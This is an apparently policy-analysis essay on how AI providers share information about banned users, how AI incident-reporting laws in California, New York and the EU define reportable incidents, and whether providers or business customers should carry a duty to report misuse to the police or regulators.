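When a banned user moves to another provider, the new one normally doesn't know about the ban. The main private channel between providers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All of its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. These categories are narrower than their names suggest. A vulnerability is a flaw in a model's safeguards, such as a new jailbreak. A separate Forum brief defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or manipulate it.

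If Anthropic discovered a jailbreak that also worked on ChatGPT, the company could share it through the Frontier Model Forum. The technical traces of someone stealing access to models would seem to fit the scheme too. A romance scammer who uses a chatbot in the ordinary way probably wouldn't, and neither would a teenager who describes a shooting. The Forum's *Progress Update* takes its examples from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and from advanced cyberattacks. This focus leaves out most misuse, but it is reasonable for a young scheme, because companies that start exchanging the names of suspicious users would have to answer hard questions about privacy.

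Published threat reports cover a wider range of cases, and anyone can read them. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists a steady series from OpenAI going back to February 2024. But companies choose which cases to include, and the reports can be slow to appear. Some of the technical traces in Anthropic's September 2026 report may have been nine months old when the company published it.

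### What the incident-reporting laws cover

Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents. These laws mainly cover catastrophic or physical harm and put most of the burden on the companies that develop the models.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | In force since January 2026 |
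| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models, to a state office | A safety incident, within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | A "serious incident", without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Employers and others that use the system, to its provider and then the authorities | A "serious incident", immediately | Postponed to December 2027 for workplace systems |

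The definitions are narrow. In California, a critical safety incident includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The model must also have behaved in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The other triggers are stolen model weights that lead to injury or death, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer.

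The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have met this definition, because the shooter killed eight people, injured about two dozen, and carried out the attack herself. The October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance was far above the damage threshold, but people directed it, and Binance, as a cryptocurrency exchange, has no duty to report under SB 53.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers any case in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A similar shooting in Europe might count if a chatbot's advice had contributed to it, but the provider would report it only after the shooting. When OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, nobody had been hurt, so there would have been no incident to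 report.

Incident reports are useful for learning, and regulators can compare them across companies, but the reports usually come too late to stop an attack under way. In another break-in that Anthropic described, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues for keeping incident reporting separate from information sharing for similar reasons. It warns that a scheme combining the two could be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, but the distinction is sound.

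None of these channels is designed for a pattern of misuse that an employer discovers. Suppose a bank notices that criminals have hijacked three of its employees' AI accounts and are using them to write the same scam. The bank isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, and the developers' reporting duties don't apply to it. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a scam falls far below the threshold. The EU's rules for employers aren't in force yet, and they will apply only if the AI system is high-risk and the harm is serious. The bank's best option is to contact the AI provider's abuse team, which can look for the same script in other customers' accounts but doesn't have to tell the bank what it finds.

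### Who should carry the duty

One argument for relying on **providers** is that they can see misuse that employers can't. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had no employer reading her prompts, and only a provider can see that one attacker is spreading his requests across keys stolen from ten companies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* argues for bringing consumer chatbots under a statutory regime, partly because OpenAI made its decision about the shooter alone. Lee's *British Columbia is suing OpenAI* reports that Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of British Columbia, would go further and require companies to report such threats to the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also criticises self-regulation. He told Bond that those who look at the safety systems are "the same people who make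 money from it".

One objection to requiring providers to report misuse is that they often lack the fact that would settle a case. If the law punishes them for staying silent but not for reporting too much, they will report penetration testers, crime novelists and lawyers working on hacking cases. Supporters can answer by limiting the duty to credible threats to life, requiring a human to review each case, and protecting providers that made a reasonable decision and recorded their reasons. The duty would then exclude fraud and most cybercrime, where context matters more and a short delay is less likely to lead to a death.

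The case for relying on customers is that they have the context. A hospital or bank can check an employee's role, interview them and look at what they did next. It also answers to a regulator that can inspect its records and, in some cases, revoke its licence. This strengthens the case, because a regulator has much more power over a bank than any AI provider does. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards depend on a similar division of work.

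Critics can point to LKM, the French agency whose business was apparently the misuse, or to any respectable company that quietly dismisses a wrongdoer. Defenders of the customer's role could reply that a regulator can punish companies that stay silent, and that the provider can refuse this arrangement to companies that nobody supervises. That reply works for banks, but not for a ten-person start-up or for consumer accounts.

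Others object to both, because either way a private company reads people's conversations and decides whom to report, with few limits on what it may look for. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes using online-harms legislation to regulate chatbots. The piece was written when ministers were considering pressing companies to report more from private chats. An Epoch Times opinion piece on the bill, republished by a Canadian civil liberties group, predicts that unclear duties and large fines will lead AI companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police.

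The prediction is plausible even though the bill doesn't require companies to report threats to the police, because a company facing a fine of 5% of its revenue will tend to be cautious. People also confide in chatbots about violent thoughts they don't intend to act on. Some may stop if they believe the company could tell the police, and lose a chance to be talked out of those thoughts.

The best reply to critics of Bill C-34 is that providers already monitor and report users. OpenAI scans conversations, bans users and contacts the police under rules that it wrote and can change at will. Rejecting the bill would leave that system in place and remove the prospect of an outside audit. The critics' strongest answer is to demand limits along with the audit: a published threshold, a deadline for deleting cleared cases, and notice to the person afterwards unless it would endanger someone or harm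 an investigation. Any law that creates a duty to report should include these limits. They would put little burden on providers and would at least let a user whom OpenAI had wrongly reported find out.

Different parties can hold the duty to report different kinds of misuse. The provider should report credible threats to life directly to the police, because waiting for a customer to review them wastes time and most users who make such threats have no employer involved. When the misuse happens inside a regulated business, the business can investigate first and report to its own regulator. The provider could then send the regulator a count of the serious alerts it had raised with that business. If a bank received 30 alerts in a year and reported two, the regulator would know to ask about the other 28, without anyone at the provider having to read any prompts.
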